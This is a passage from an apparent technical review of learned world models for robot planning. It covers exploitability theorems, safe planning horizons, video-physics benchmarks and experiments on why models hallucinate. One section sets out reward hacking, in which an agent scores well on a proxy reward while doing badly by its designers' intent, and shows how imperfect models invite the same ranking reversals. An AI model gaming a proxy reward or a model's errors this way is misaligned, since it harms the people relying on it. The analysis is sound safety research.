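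The figure of 2.5 is probably too high for plans that resemble each other, because their errors will be similar. If the model makes the floor too slippery for every plan, all the scores fall together and the choice may not change. But a bell curve leaves out the rare, large mistakes that a search is good at finding. If a glitch in the model makes 1% of plans look wonderful, someone who checks ten random plans will probably miss it. A planner that draws 100 independent plans has a 63% chance of including at least one affected plan, and with 1,000 it is almost certain to. It will then choose an affected plan, because those have the highest scores.

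Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy measurement and combining it with prior beliefs. If true values and errors are equally spread out, a plan that scores 2 points above average is probably only about 1 point better than average. Shrinking every score by the same proportion corrects the expectation but leaves the choice of plan unchanged. The choice changes only when some scores are less reliable than others, which is the reasoning behind penalties for uncertainty. Ben-Haim questions where the necessary probabilities would come from. They are hard to obtain for a video model, which gives little sign of when its predictions are unreliable.

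### When the order is wrong

An agent can choose the better plan without exact scores. A model that overrates every plan by 10 points leads to the same choice as a perfect one. The robot in the aisle, however, ranked its plans in the wrong order. Once its model had lost the worker, plan C scored 1.9 points higher than plan F, when F was really better by 8.1.

Because planning depends on order, a more accurate model can be worse for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of LeWorldModel, a model that predicts compressed states, on a navigation task called TwoRoom. The version with the worst one-step predictions was clearly the best at planning for distant goals. On the same episodes, it succeeded in 23 where one of the more accurate versions failed, and the reverse happened in only two. With only three versions, the comparison cannot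 rule out another explanation, such as how many past frames each one used.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traces a mismatch of this kind to the way the planner scored the predictions. Under the published scoring rule, success fell from 94% for nearby goals to 26% for distant ones. With a rule based on time, it was 98% for both. A simpler replacement rule raised success on distant goals to 88%, and the most accurate predictor became the best planner. Safety testers therefore have to examine the model and the scoring rule together.

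### Two older ways to judge a model

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced for a different purpose, limits how wrong a model can be about the total reward of a policy. It uses a *discount factor*, written γ, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. If γ is 0.99, a reward one step later counts for 99% as much. The *effective horizon*,

H = 1/(1 − γ),

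is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, in this case 100. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is also H.

The lemma also uses a measure of the model's error, δ. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment assign to any event at the next step, in any state and after any action. A δ of 0.01 means that the model's probability for any such event is off by at most one percentage point. If the model's rewards are correct, the original lemma limits the error in a policy's total reward to δH(H − 1). With δ = 0.01 and H = 100, the limit is 99, and the largest possible error is 100. With H = 200, the limit is 398, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 200.

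Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found out why. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They instead followed the part that the predicted and real futures still have in common. After t steps, this overlap is at least (1 − δ)^t. For 32 steps and δ = 0.01 that is 72%, the same calculation as for the rollouts above, but without any assumption of independence. Their limit on the error is

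δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1)),

or about 50 when H is 100. Lobel and Parr also constructed a pair of environments that reaches the limit exactly, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

The same result implies that if an agent adopts the policy with the highest value in the model, it loses at most twice this amount compared with the best policy in the real environment. At an effective horizon of 100, twice 50 is the largest loss possible, so the guarantee is almost useless.

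*Value equivalence* is a less demanding standard. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model of limited size should spend its capacity on what planning will use. They compare models by their *Bellman updates*, which estimate how good a state is by adding the next reward to the discounted value of the state the policy leads to. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and ways of valuing states if they always give the same updates. A model could get the curtain's colour wrong and still be value equivalent to the real aisle.

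As a model is required to be right about more policies and value functions, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. In a world with ten states and four actions, four suitably varied policies and ten value functions are enough to identify the true model. A model can therefore be simple because it is right about only a few policies, but a search for better policies soon goes beyond those.

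MuZero predicts rewards, moves and values instead of images. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that, under a smoothness assumption, a variant of MuZero's training objective also pushes the model towards value equivalence for the policy that collects the data. But *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that when chance affects what happens next, the correct values do not always minimise MuZero's training error, even if its model of the environment is perfect.

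He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far the equivalence extends in practice. They trained between 20 and 30 agents on each of three games without randomness, and compared the rewards the models predicted with the real ones. The predictions became less accurate as the policy being tested differed more from the one that had collected the data. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours moves to which its policy network gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves. This safeguard is useful, but it works by limiting how much the search explores other moves.

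### The exploitability theorem

Neither of these standards directly asks whether a model keeps policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which appeared in May, makes this its definition of safety. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, meaning its average total discounted reward. A model and the real environment are *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

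J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

In other words, π′ looks better in the model even though π is really better. The theorem excludes *trivial* models, in which every policy has the same value, and pairs of *equivalent* models, which put all the policies in the same order. For any other pair, exploitation is possible whenever the set of policies contains an *open subset*. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, together with all the policies that differ from it only slightly. A policy that chooses its actions with adjustable probabilities normally belongs to such a set.

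A small example shows why. Suppose that a delivery robot's policy has two adjustable probabilities, p for taking a short cut and q for slowing down at a blind corner. In the model nobody ever stands behind the corner, so slowing down makes no difference. For small changes in the policy, the two values change like this:

change in J_model = 1.0 × change in p

change in J_real = 0.9 × change in p + 0.4 × change in q

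The model is nearly right about the shortcut. But if training raises p by 0.01 and lowers q by 0.03, the policy's value rises by 0.01 in the model and falls by 0.003 in reality. The policies before and after this change are an exploitable pair.

The rates in each line form a *gradient*, which points in the direction of the value's fastest increase. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises the value in the model and lowers the real value. The set of policies has to contain an open subset to leave room for this change.

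The harder case is a model whose gradient points the same way as the real one throughout the open subset. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, so its behavior in a small region determines its behavior everywhere. If the gradients agree in the region, they agree for all policies that give every action a nonzero probability. The paper shows that the two models must then rank all policies identically, which makes them equivalent, and the theorem has already excluded equivalent models.

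The theorem still applies if the agent is restricted to the set of all policies whose value is within some small distance of the best, or to the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open subsets.

### The link to reward hacking

The definition adapts one for *reward hacking*, in which an agent does well by the reward it was given but badly by the one its designers intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares two reward functions in one environment, while the new paper compares two environments with one reward function. In the 2022 paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot gets points only for the attic, it will rate cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner would prefer the other two rooms cleaned. If it gets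 points for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, because whenever the robot rates one option above another, the owner either agrees or is indifferent.

That second arrangement is safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can clean rooms with some probability, then cleaning the attic one day in ten earns more points than cleaning the kitchen every day, though the owner would much prefer the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a conflict between two rewards always exists when the set of policies contains an open subset, unless the rewards are equivalent or one of them is trivial.

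The proof of the earlier theorem relies on a policy's value being proportional to the rewards. Value isn't proportional to the transition probabilities, so the new paper's proof uses the argument about ratios of polynomials, which also yields the earlier theorem as a special case. The paper also shows that for every exploitable pair of policies, there is a false reward function that would cause the same reversal in the real environment. The converse is false, because if rewards depend only on the action and not on where it leads, a wrong reward can mislead the agent but a wrong model of the environment cannot.

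This link is loose, because the constructed reward may not resemble anything a designer would write. Still, it means that a correct reward is not enough. For example, a perfect penalty for hitting people will not affect a robot's plans if its model contains no people.

Skalse and colleagues had found an exception. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always an imperfect reward that causes no reversals. The 2026 paper adds a minor condition that the original proof had overlooked. It also shows that this guarantee does not extend to world models, using a counterexample with two states and three policies. The first policy earns the full reward at every step, the second never earns any, and the third earns it in only one of the states. Whatever the model predicts about movement between the states, the third policy ranks between the other two.

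In this counterexample, all models rank the three policies correctly, so nothing can go wrong. The guarantee fails only because no two models disagree. Finite lists of policies can allow exploitation, as the plans in the aisle did, but the counterexample does not show that every finite list must. The paper leaves open which finite lists allow a model that is imperfect but safe in this sense. A developer with a short list of policies could try to check whether the model ranks them correctly.

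### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

The theorem treats a reversal of 0.003 points in the same way as a fatal one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance, ε. A pair of policies now counts only if π is really better by more than ε and π′ looks better in the model by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and δ as defined for the simulation lemma, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

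H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The paper calls this the *safe horizon*. If δ is 0.01 and the designer tolerates reversals of up to 1 point, then 4ε/δ is 400, its square root is 20, and H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps.

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's limit. For the order of two policies to be wrong by more than ε on both sides, the model must misjudge at least one of them by more than ε. If the limit on the error is no larger than ε, this cannot happen. Turning the formula round gives the largest reversal possible at a chosen horizon:

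ε = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1)).

At 100 steps and δ = 0.01, this is 0.99 × 100 divided by 1.99, or about 50 out of a possible 100.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Largest possible reversal at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 91 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 50 |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 1 |

Planning about ten times as far ahead takes a model about a hundred times as accurate.

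The worst case can arise in an ordinary situation. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step until it has an accident, and nothing afterwards. At each step it chooses between two aisles, one safe and the other with a 1% chance of an accident, but the model swaps their risks. With a discount factor of 0.99, always using the safe aisle is worth 100 points and always using the other is worth about 50. The model's predictions for a single step are never off by more than one percentage point, yet it values the dangerous aisle about 50 points above the safe one.

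### What the theorems can support

These results assume a finite number of states, which the agent can observe. A robot with a camera has infinitely many possible states and can't fully observe them. The measure δ is a particular problem because it doesn't reflect how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If the real gripper ends up at exactly 5 centimetres and the model predicts exactly 5.001, the real and predicted outcomes don't overlap, so δ is 1, its maximum. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε, or two steps in the example. Because δ also covers every state and action, including untested ones, nobody can calculate it from an average test score. Developers can't use the formula to certify a video model, but it shows how quickly the required accuracy rises with the horizon.

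The theorem also does not show that an optimiser will find a bad pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability, in their version, is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any reversal, including those involving excellent behaviour that the proxy rates poorly and that training would probably never discover. How likely a search is to find a harmful reversal depends on where it starts, how long it runs, and whether the model's errors raise the scores of harmful policies. The optimizer's curse is a reason to expect searches to find such reversals, since they favour policies whose scores are too high, but only experiments that train agents inside learned models can show how often this happens.

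A reversal means that the agent gets less reward than it could have, perhaps because it arrives late, which may not harm anyone. And if the reward function leaves out injuries, a model could rank every policy correctly by that reward and still lead the agent to hurt someone.

A rollout can be useful even if it is longer than the safe horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that when an agent estimates its model from limited data, planning with a shorter horizon can produce a better policy, even if the task has a long one. But an agent that stops a rollout early has to estimate the value of everything after that point, and that estimate can also be wrong.

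In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that this second error can be the larger one. Their agents learned from fixed sets of recorded data and routinely used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, the agents did about as well as the leading cautious methods, and they set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated the value of what came after the rollout. Longer rollouts reduce the influence of that estimate, which, with a discount factor of 0.99, keeps 53% of its weight after 64 steps and less than 1% after 512. Ni and colleagues trained several models and ended a rollout where the models' predictions disagreed too much, so its length depended on how well the data covered the situation.

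## Tests of whether generated video obeys physics

Researchers can test a video model's physics by filming a row of falling dominoes and checking whether a generated row falls the same way, though nobody can measure δ, the error in the safe-horizon formula, for such a model. Most of these tests examine general video generators, which turn a caption or an opening picture into a clip. Developers build many robot world models on these generators, so faults in the generators' physics may carry over to the robot models.

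### Simulating and rendering

In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora in the report *Video generation models as world simulators*. OpenAI described larger video models as "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world", but acknowledged that Sora got basic events wrong, such as glass shattering.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière asked in an essay that year what simulating the world would involve. In a game, the physics engine calculates how objects move, using properties like their mass, and a separate renderer draws the result. A convincing clip of a falling cup doesn't show that the network that generated it represented the cup's weight. Millière doubted that Sora simulates in this strict sense, though it may have learned to represent some physical properties of a scene.

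Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, put the optimistic view into two formulas:

next state = F(present state, input)

next frame = R(next state)

F is a hidden world model and R is a renderer. Yue and colleagues concede that a real generator is a single mapping from input to video, so F and R describe what it might be doing and can't be extracted and inspected as separate parts. Hansen and Wang's model does have a separate dynamics network and decoder, but the code passed between them is a compressed picture in which no specific part represents mass or friction.

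Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *From Generation to Simulation*, arguing that today's world models sample likely-looking continuations, whereas a physics engine solves equations. Of the 163 working systems in their survey, only six let a user look up an object's state or a physical parameter during a run. This lack of access is a serious drawback for anyone investigating an accident. But the contrast between sampling and solving seems overdrawn. A planning agent needs the right probabilities for what follows each action, and a sampler that got them right would work just as well as a physics engine. The advantage of equations is that they give a reason to expect right answers in situations nobody has recorded.

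Researchers disagree about whether people simulate and render separately. People with aphantasia report that they cannot form mental pictures at will, yet many can rotate shapes in their heads about as well as anyone else. Balaban and Ullman take this as evidence that the mind can simulate without rendering. Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, reply that these people may still use detailed perceptual information without experiencing it as a picture. If so, a world model that discards visual detail to save computation may lose information it needs for spatial reasoning.

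### The case for learning physics by watching

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, set out the main argument in favour. To predict the next frame, a model has to know that things fall down and that juice colours water. Language models learned a great deal from a similarly simple task, predicting the next word. The main objection is that a model that only watches never gets to push anything, so it may be unable to tell what causes an event from what merely comes before it. (Robot recordings that include the motor commands partly answer this objection, because they show what followed when the robot did something.)

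The best evidence that video training teaches more than appearances comes from Google DeepMind's Veo 3. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the model by giving it a picture and an instruction, without any extra training, and generated 18,384 videos in all. In one task, a red circle had to slide through a maze without crossing a wall. On five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 produced at least one correct video in ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier. A language model given the same pictures could not reliably solve the mazes, so Veo 3's success seems to come at least partly from the video model itself.

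The evidence on physics is thinner. Wiedemer and colleagues show Veo 3 handling buoyancy, air resistance and flammability, but only in examples they judged themselves, with twelve attempts per task. One success in ten attempts is also less useful to a robot than it sounds, because nobody can check which of ten predictions about a cup is right until the cup has fallen or stayed put, whereas a program can check in advance which of ten paths through a maze is legal. A month later, in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on their own tasks. It did well on short, local motion and poorly on long chains of cause and effect, and they judged it "not yet reliable" as a reasoner working alone.

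### Continuing a filmed event

Motamed and colleagues built the best-known physics test, Physics-IQ, from real recordings. They staged 66 small experiments, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and filmed each one twice from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), 38 of the experiments concern solid objects, 15 fluids, eight optics, three heat and two magnetism. The model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a description of the scene, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

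Software marks the pixels that change from frame to frame and compares the real and generated videos in four ways: where things move, where and when they move, how much they move in each place, and how closely the pixels match. The first measure divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. If movement covers 1,000 pixels in each video and the two areas share 600, the overlap is 600/1,400, or 0.43. Two real takes of the same experiment also differ, so the benchmark divides the model's overlap by theirs. If the real takes overlap by 0.70, the model scores 0.43/0.70, or 61%, on this measure. A score of 100% means that the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is. The benchmark has no human baseline.

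In January 2025, the best of the early models scored 29.5. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) have since revised the test in *Physics-IQ Verified*. They checked the 198 videos used for scoring and found that 69 had unclear prompts. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed. In 59 videos, movement unrelated to the experiment affected the score. They corrected both faults and began scoring each video separately, so that every experiment counts equally.

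On the corrected test, six models scored between 25.3 and 34.8, with Grok Imagine Video in first place. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. Better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because the camera stopped moving in its videos. The software counts camera motion as movement everywhere in the picture.

Sora 2's score with the original prompts also fell over time, from 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 to 16.0 in December and 15.7 the following April. Rädsch and colleagues do not explain the drop. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a model hosted by another company cannot assume the result will still hold a few months later.

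In the newest results, from *PhysLoop* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored 48.1, Google's Gemini Omni 31.7 and MiniMax's H3 28.1. These models continued a three-second clip instead of a single frame, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those from June. Still, only Seedance scored well above all the earlier results.

A generated video can lose points on Physics-IQ even when its physics is plausible. A candle flame, for example, may flicker naturally but at different moments from the filmed one. *PSC-Gen* (2026) therefore leaves the three candle videos out of its main comparison. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) raised Wan 2.2's score on the original test from 38.3 to 44.9 by guiding the model through an event in stages. The score therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model,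 and a robot may not get instructions as careful as these.

### Asking people, or another model

Tests that have no real footage to compare against rely on judges. In VideoPhy-2, from 2025, people watched clips generated from captions about 200 kinds of action and rated how well each clip followed its caption and how plausible its physics was. On the harder captions, the best early model did well on both only 22% of the time. *Phantom* (2026) reports a method that improved its base model's caption score by 13.1% but its physics score by only 2.6%, so following the caption was apparently easier to improve than getting the physics right. WorldModelBench, also from 2025, collected 67,000 human labels on the output of 14 models and used them to train an automated judge.

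Automated judges are cheap, but their scores can be misleading. Chen and colleagues compared plain video generators with a system that separates simulation from rendering. In that system, the language model GPT-6 Astra writes a scene, a physics simulator calculates the motion, and Seedance 2.5 redraws the result to look more realistic. People rated the videos for 100 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5, and an automated judge from the original VideoPhy test scored the physics.

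| System | Physics (people) | Realism (people) | Physics (automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni | 3.11 | 3.82 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax H3 | 3.63 | 4.27 | 23.0 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 21.5 |
| Simulator, not redrawn | 3.94 | 2.59 | 12.5 |
| Simulator, redrawn by Seedance | 4.06 | 3.72 | 15.3 |

People rated the physics of both simulator versions higher, whereas the automated judge rated all three plain generators higher. Chen and colleagues suspect that automated judges favour the visual style of video generators and miss errors that occur between the few frames they sample. H3 also scored below Gemini Omni on Physics-IQ, although people rated H3's physics clearly better.

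Redrawing can also spoil correct motion. Three annotators checked 2,500 videos that the system had already accepted. In 17% of their judgements, they found either that the physics didn't fit the task or that redrawing had changed the simulated movement.

IntPhys 2, another test from 2025, suggests one reason automated judges struggle. It adapts a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that should be impossible. A model sees matched videos and has to tell the possible event from the impossible one. For example, an object passes behind a screen and either comes out again or has vanished. Most of the models tested scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people were nearly perfect. The models that did poorly included vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and video and are the usual automated judges.

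### Changing one detail

A planner needs to know how the future would differ if it acted differently, and none of these tests covers that. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 319 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair start from the same real frame, taken from recordings of driving or of robot arms. They differ in one physical detail, and neither mentions the result. For example, a car pulls away gently in one prompt and as fast as it can in the other.

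An automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares the two videos and answers four yes-or-no questions: whether the actions differ as the prompts say, whether the videos start alike and then separate in a physically plausible way, whether the background stays the same, and whether the final states differ in the right direction. The judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (84%). Cai and colleagues did not measure how well people would predict the differences, though most drivers know that braking harder stops a car sooner.

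Grok Imagine had the highest average of nine models, at 51.7%, and Veo 3.1 was just behind. Four models with downloadable weights averaged 27.8%. Even these averages probably overstate performance, because a model that ignored the change and made the same video twice would score about 25% by always passing the background question. The question about final states is more informative for planning. Grok Imagine passed it 45% of the time, and the four downloadable models passed it between 11% and 17% of the time.

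Success depended on which physical quantity changed. Across all the models, the final states differed correctly in 40% of pairs about force or speed, but in only 14% of pairs about how slippery a surface was and 7% of pairs about an object's mass. Cai and colleagues note that friction is arguably no harder to simulate than force. They think visibility is the more likely explanation, since a hard launch looks dramatic while a full box looks just like an empty one.

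They also argue that single-video tests hide these failures. HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check on 64% of individual videos but only 12% of pairs. In the 314 cases where both videos passed every individual check, the paired physics check failed 13% of the time and the final states were wrong 8% of the time. Most failures therefore came with another fault that a careful viewer could have noticed. The wrong final states in those 314 cases are the most worrying for a planner, because it could not detect them from either video alone.

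### Robot scenes and a change of ranking

*WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR) compared five video models on two sets of robot recordings. GR1 has 92 clips of a humanoid robot picking things up and putting them down, and AgiBot has 210 clips of a two-armed robot in a kitchen. A detector looked for each object in every frame, and software counted how often objects appeared from nowhere, vanished, drifted or jumped compared with the real recording. The score combines these events, and lower is better.

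| Model | GR1 score (rank) | AgiBot score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Predict2 | 0.396 (1) | 0.699 (5) |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.436 (2) | 0.630 (2) |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.482 (3) | 0.596 (1) |
| Cosmos Predict2.5 | 0.501 (4) | 0.682 (4) |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.518 (5) | 0.661 (3) |

Predict2, which Nvidia designed for robots, was the best model on GR1 and the worst on AgiBot. Khose and colleagues suggest that its robot training helped in familiar scenes and hurt in unfamiliar ones. That fits the scores, although Predict2.5 is also a robot model and came fourth on both tests. The gaps on AgiBot are also fairly small, and the comparison relies on one detector. If the detector fails to detect a cup for long enough, the software will record that the cup has vanished. Even so, the GR1 results would have been a poor basis for choosing a model for AgiBot's kitchen scenes.

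The newer Predict2.5 did worse than its predecessor on GR1 because its videos contained more objects that should not have been there. The decline was uneven, which the average doesn't show. Many clips were about as good as before, but a small group became extremely bad.

Khose and colleagues then adapted both Cosmos models to control a simulated robot arm. The policy based on Predict2 succeeded in 95% of attempts, and the one based on Predict2.5 in 87%. This matches the ranking by invented objects, but with only two models the match could easily be a coincidence.

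### Why a realistic video can have wrong physics

Motamed and colleagues found no relation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they matched real events. This is likely because a generator learns to reproduce pixels, and most pixels in a street scene belong to buildings, road and sky. A car that stops two metres too late changes few of them. Friction and mass aren't visible in the first frame, so the model can only infer them from context, and the most common outcome in its training data is usually a good prediction. Kang and colleagues tested explanations of this kind by training models from scratch.

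Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, distinguish errors of appearance, like a blurred texture, from errors in how things change, like a glass that shatters before it lands. They argue that only the second kind makes a model unfit for safety-critical decisions. They still call visual realism necessary for a world model, which seems too strong, because PlaNet plans without generating images, and the simulator in PhysLoop produced the least realistic videos in the table but some of the best physics.

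### Errors that could hurt someone

Vanishing objects, like the worker behind the curtain, are the most obvious danger. An invented object usually only causes a delay, though braking hard for one on a motorway could cause a crash. Khose and colleagues give more weight to invented objects, with 10 points for an object that appears and 8 for one that vanishes, because they are concerned about policies learning to reach for things that aren't there. For a robot working near people, the weights should be reversed.

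*Missing contact* makes rough behaviour look harmless. In one of PhysLoop's tasks, a row of dominoes should have knocked over a vase. In H3's video, each domino fell plausibly, one after another, but the vase stayed standing. A robot planning with such a model would predict no damage, so it would have no reason to keep the dominoes away from the vase.

*Wrong stopping distances* are harder to see because each clip looks fine by itself. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 6 metres to stop on a dry road, where it might slow by 8 metres per second every second. On ice, where it might slow by only 2, it needs 25 metres. A generator that produces much the same clip for both surfaces is therefore wrong by up to 19 metres on one of them.

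Benchmark scores can conceal this error. Suppose a real robot rolls 1.6 metres and hits a worker standing at 1.5 metres, while the generated robot stops at 1.4 metres. If only the robot's track counts as movement, the two tracks overlap by 1.4/1.6, or 88%. The overlap would be the same if the real robot had stopped at 1.4 metres and the model had wrongly predicted the collision. The measure therefore gives the same score to a mistake that injures someone and a mistake that delays a delivery.

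### When the agent chooses the action

In all these tests, someone other than the planning agent decides what happens in the scene. Physics-IQ tests whether a model can continue an event already under way. What-If World is closer to planning because it includes two alternatives, but researchers wrote both in words. A robot arm needs predictions for exact motor commands, and a model that responds correctly to "press gently" may not respond correctly to two newtons more force.

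A model that is wrong about one push in 100 would score 99% on a benchmark that samples actions at random, but a planner searching for the best score may pick that push if the error makes it look good. The clips in these tests also last a few seconds at most, and the agent's choices never lead anywhere the researchers did not film.

Passive tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. A warehouse robot does not need to predict candle flames, and fresh camera images let it correct many small errors before they matter. Cai and colleagues leave open whether their scores predict how well a deployed system works, and Khose and colleagues compare only two models. Closed-loop tests such as World-in-World measure a model's usefulness more directly by letting an agent act on the model's predictions and recording whether the agent completes its task.

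## Controlled experiments on why world models hallucinate

A benchmark can show that a video model gets the motion of sliding objects wrong, but it rarely shows why, because outsiders don't know what data the model was trained on. Several research groups have therefore made their own training videos. They can leave out certain cases, such as every ball moving at medium speed, and see which predictions get worse.

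### Copying the nearest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, used a simple physics simulator to make clips of coloured shapes. Each clip showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying sideways and falling. They trained their video generators from scratch, except for a ready-made encoder and decoder, on 30,000 to 3 million clips. Each model received three frames, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and had to generate the rest.

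For sizes and speeds within the training range, the error in the rolling ball's predicted speed fell to 0.012. The measuring method accounts for 0.010 of that, so the predictions were almost perfect. Outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce this out-of-range error. A mid-sized model had an error of 0.433 after 30,000 clips, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

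They also tested new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which gives 70 possible combinations. The model broke the laws of physics in 67% of its videos of new combinations after training on six combinations, 18% after training on 30, and 10% after training on 60. The number of training clips rose with the number of combinations, so the improvement could come from more variety, more data, or both.

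In another test, Kang and colleagues kept the number of training clips at 200,000 and changed only which speeds were missing. A model trained on very slow and very fast balls, but nothing in between, generated medium-speed balls that sped up or slowed down for no reason until they resembled a training case. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. With colliding balls, it did well on missing combinations of speeds that were surrounded by training examples, but badly on combinations outside them. This is a safety problem because dangerous situations often fall outside the training data, such as when a car is faster or a load heavier than in any recording.

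Kang and colleagues conclude that the models copy the nearest training case instead of learning a rule. In one example, they trained a model only on fast balls and added mirror images of the clips, so that balls rolled both ways. Given a slow ball rolling to the right, the model sometimes made it turn round and roll left. Colour mattered most in deciding which case was nearest, followed by size, speed and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls, without exception in 1,400 tests. (It would be worrying if a driving model treated a worker in orange as it treats traffic cones, but these experiments involved only simple shapes.)

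*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites a later study in which larger models also did not extrapolate basic mechanics. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem in still images. A model trained on circles with radii from 9 to 16 could draw them from 5 to 18, and one trained on radii from 11 to 26 could draw them from 7 to at least 32. The models could therefore extrapolate somewhat, but the limits shifted with the training data. Beyond those limits, large circles began to look square.

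### What earlier training adds

Kang and colleagues' models were trained only on a few kinds of moving shape. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, instead fine-tuned six existing video generators on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training objective measured only how well the generated video matched the simulated one and contained no physical law.

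A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. The training clips barely showed this, because only 1% of their two-second segments included swings beyond 45 degrees. Yet five of the six models reproduced the effect after seeing two seconds of motion. Four of them also extrapolated to lamps that naturally swing faster or slower than any in the clips, usually without reverting to the nearest training case.

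Li and colleagues then trained two models on the same clips without the earlier video training. These fitted similar clips about twice as closely as the best of the six, but did much worse on unfamiliar scenes. When three lamps hung from the ceiling, both models merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training clip.

Kang and colleagues' result does not carry over directly to large pretrained models. Their explanation may still be correct, because the pretraining videos presumably contained many swinging objects. Nobody can say how many, a common problem with models that other people trained.

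The lamp tests also produced a kind of error that has little to do with whether a model has learned the law. When the model HunyuanVideo was given a single picture of a lamp held out at 60 degrees, it generated a video in which the lamp stayed there, as if there were no gravity. But when it was given two seconds of swinging that ended in the same position, the lamp swung properly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned how a lamp swings but being unable to infer the lamp's state from one picture. Missing data may also be a cause, because every training clip began with the lamp hanging at rest.

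*The Invisible Hand of Physics* describes a similar mismatch. A signal inside video generators can distinguish plausible from implausible motion, even when the generated video breaks the same physical laws.

Li and colleagues trained one model on lamps, double pendulums and a block that rocks during an earthquake. The model predicted brief impacts less accurately than swinging. When the block hits the floor, it should suddenly lose speed, but in the rollouts it lost at most 31% of the correct amount. Even with real frames as its history, the model produced less than half of the correct speed loss. A planner needs accurate predictions of this kind of event to foresee what happens when a robot bumps into someone.

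### Three failures and where they begin

Hansen and Wang looked for causes across a much wider range of scenes. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, with the action and reward for every step. The recordings include expert play, expert play with deliberate disturbances, random actions, and human play by keyboard. They trained their 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten. Because every task comes with its simulator, they could try new actions and compare the model's predictions with the simulator's results.

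They use a separate test for each of their three kinds of hallucination.

| Failure | Where it begins | What it looks like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Encoder and decoder | A new maze gets the walls of a familiar one | Redraw a frame and compare it with the original |
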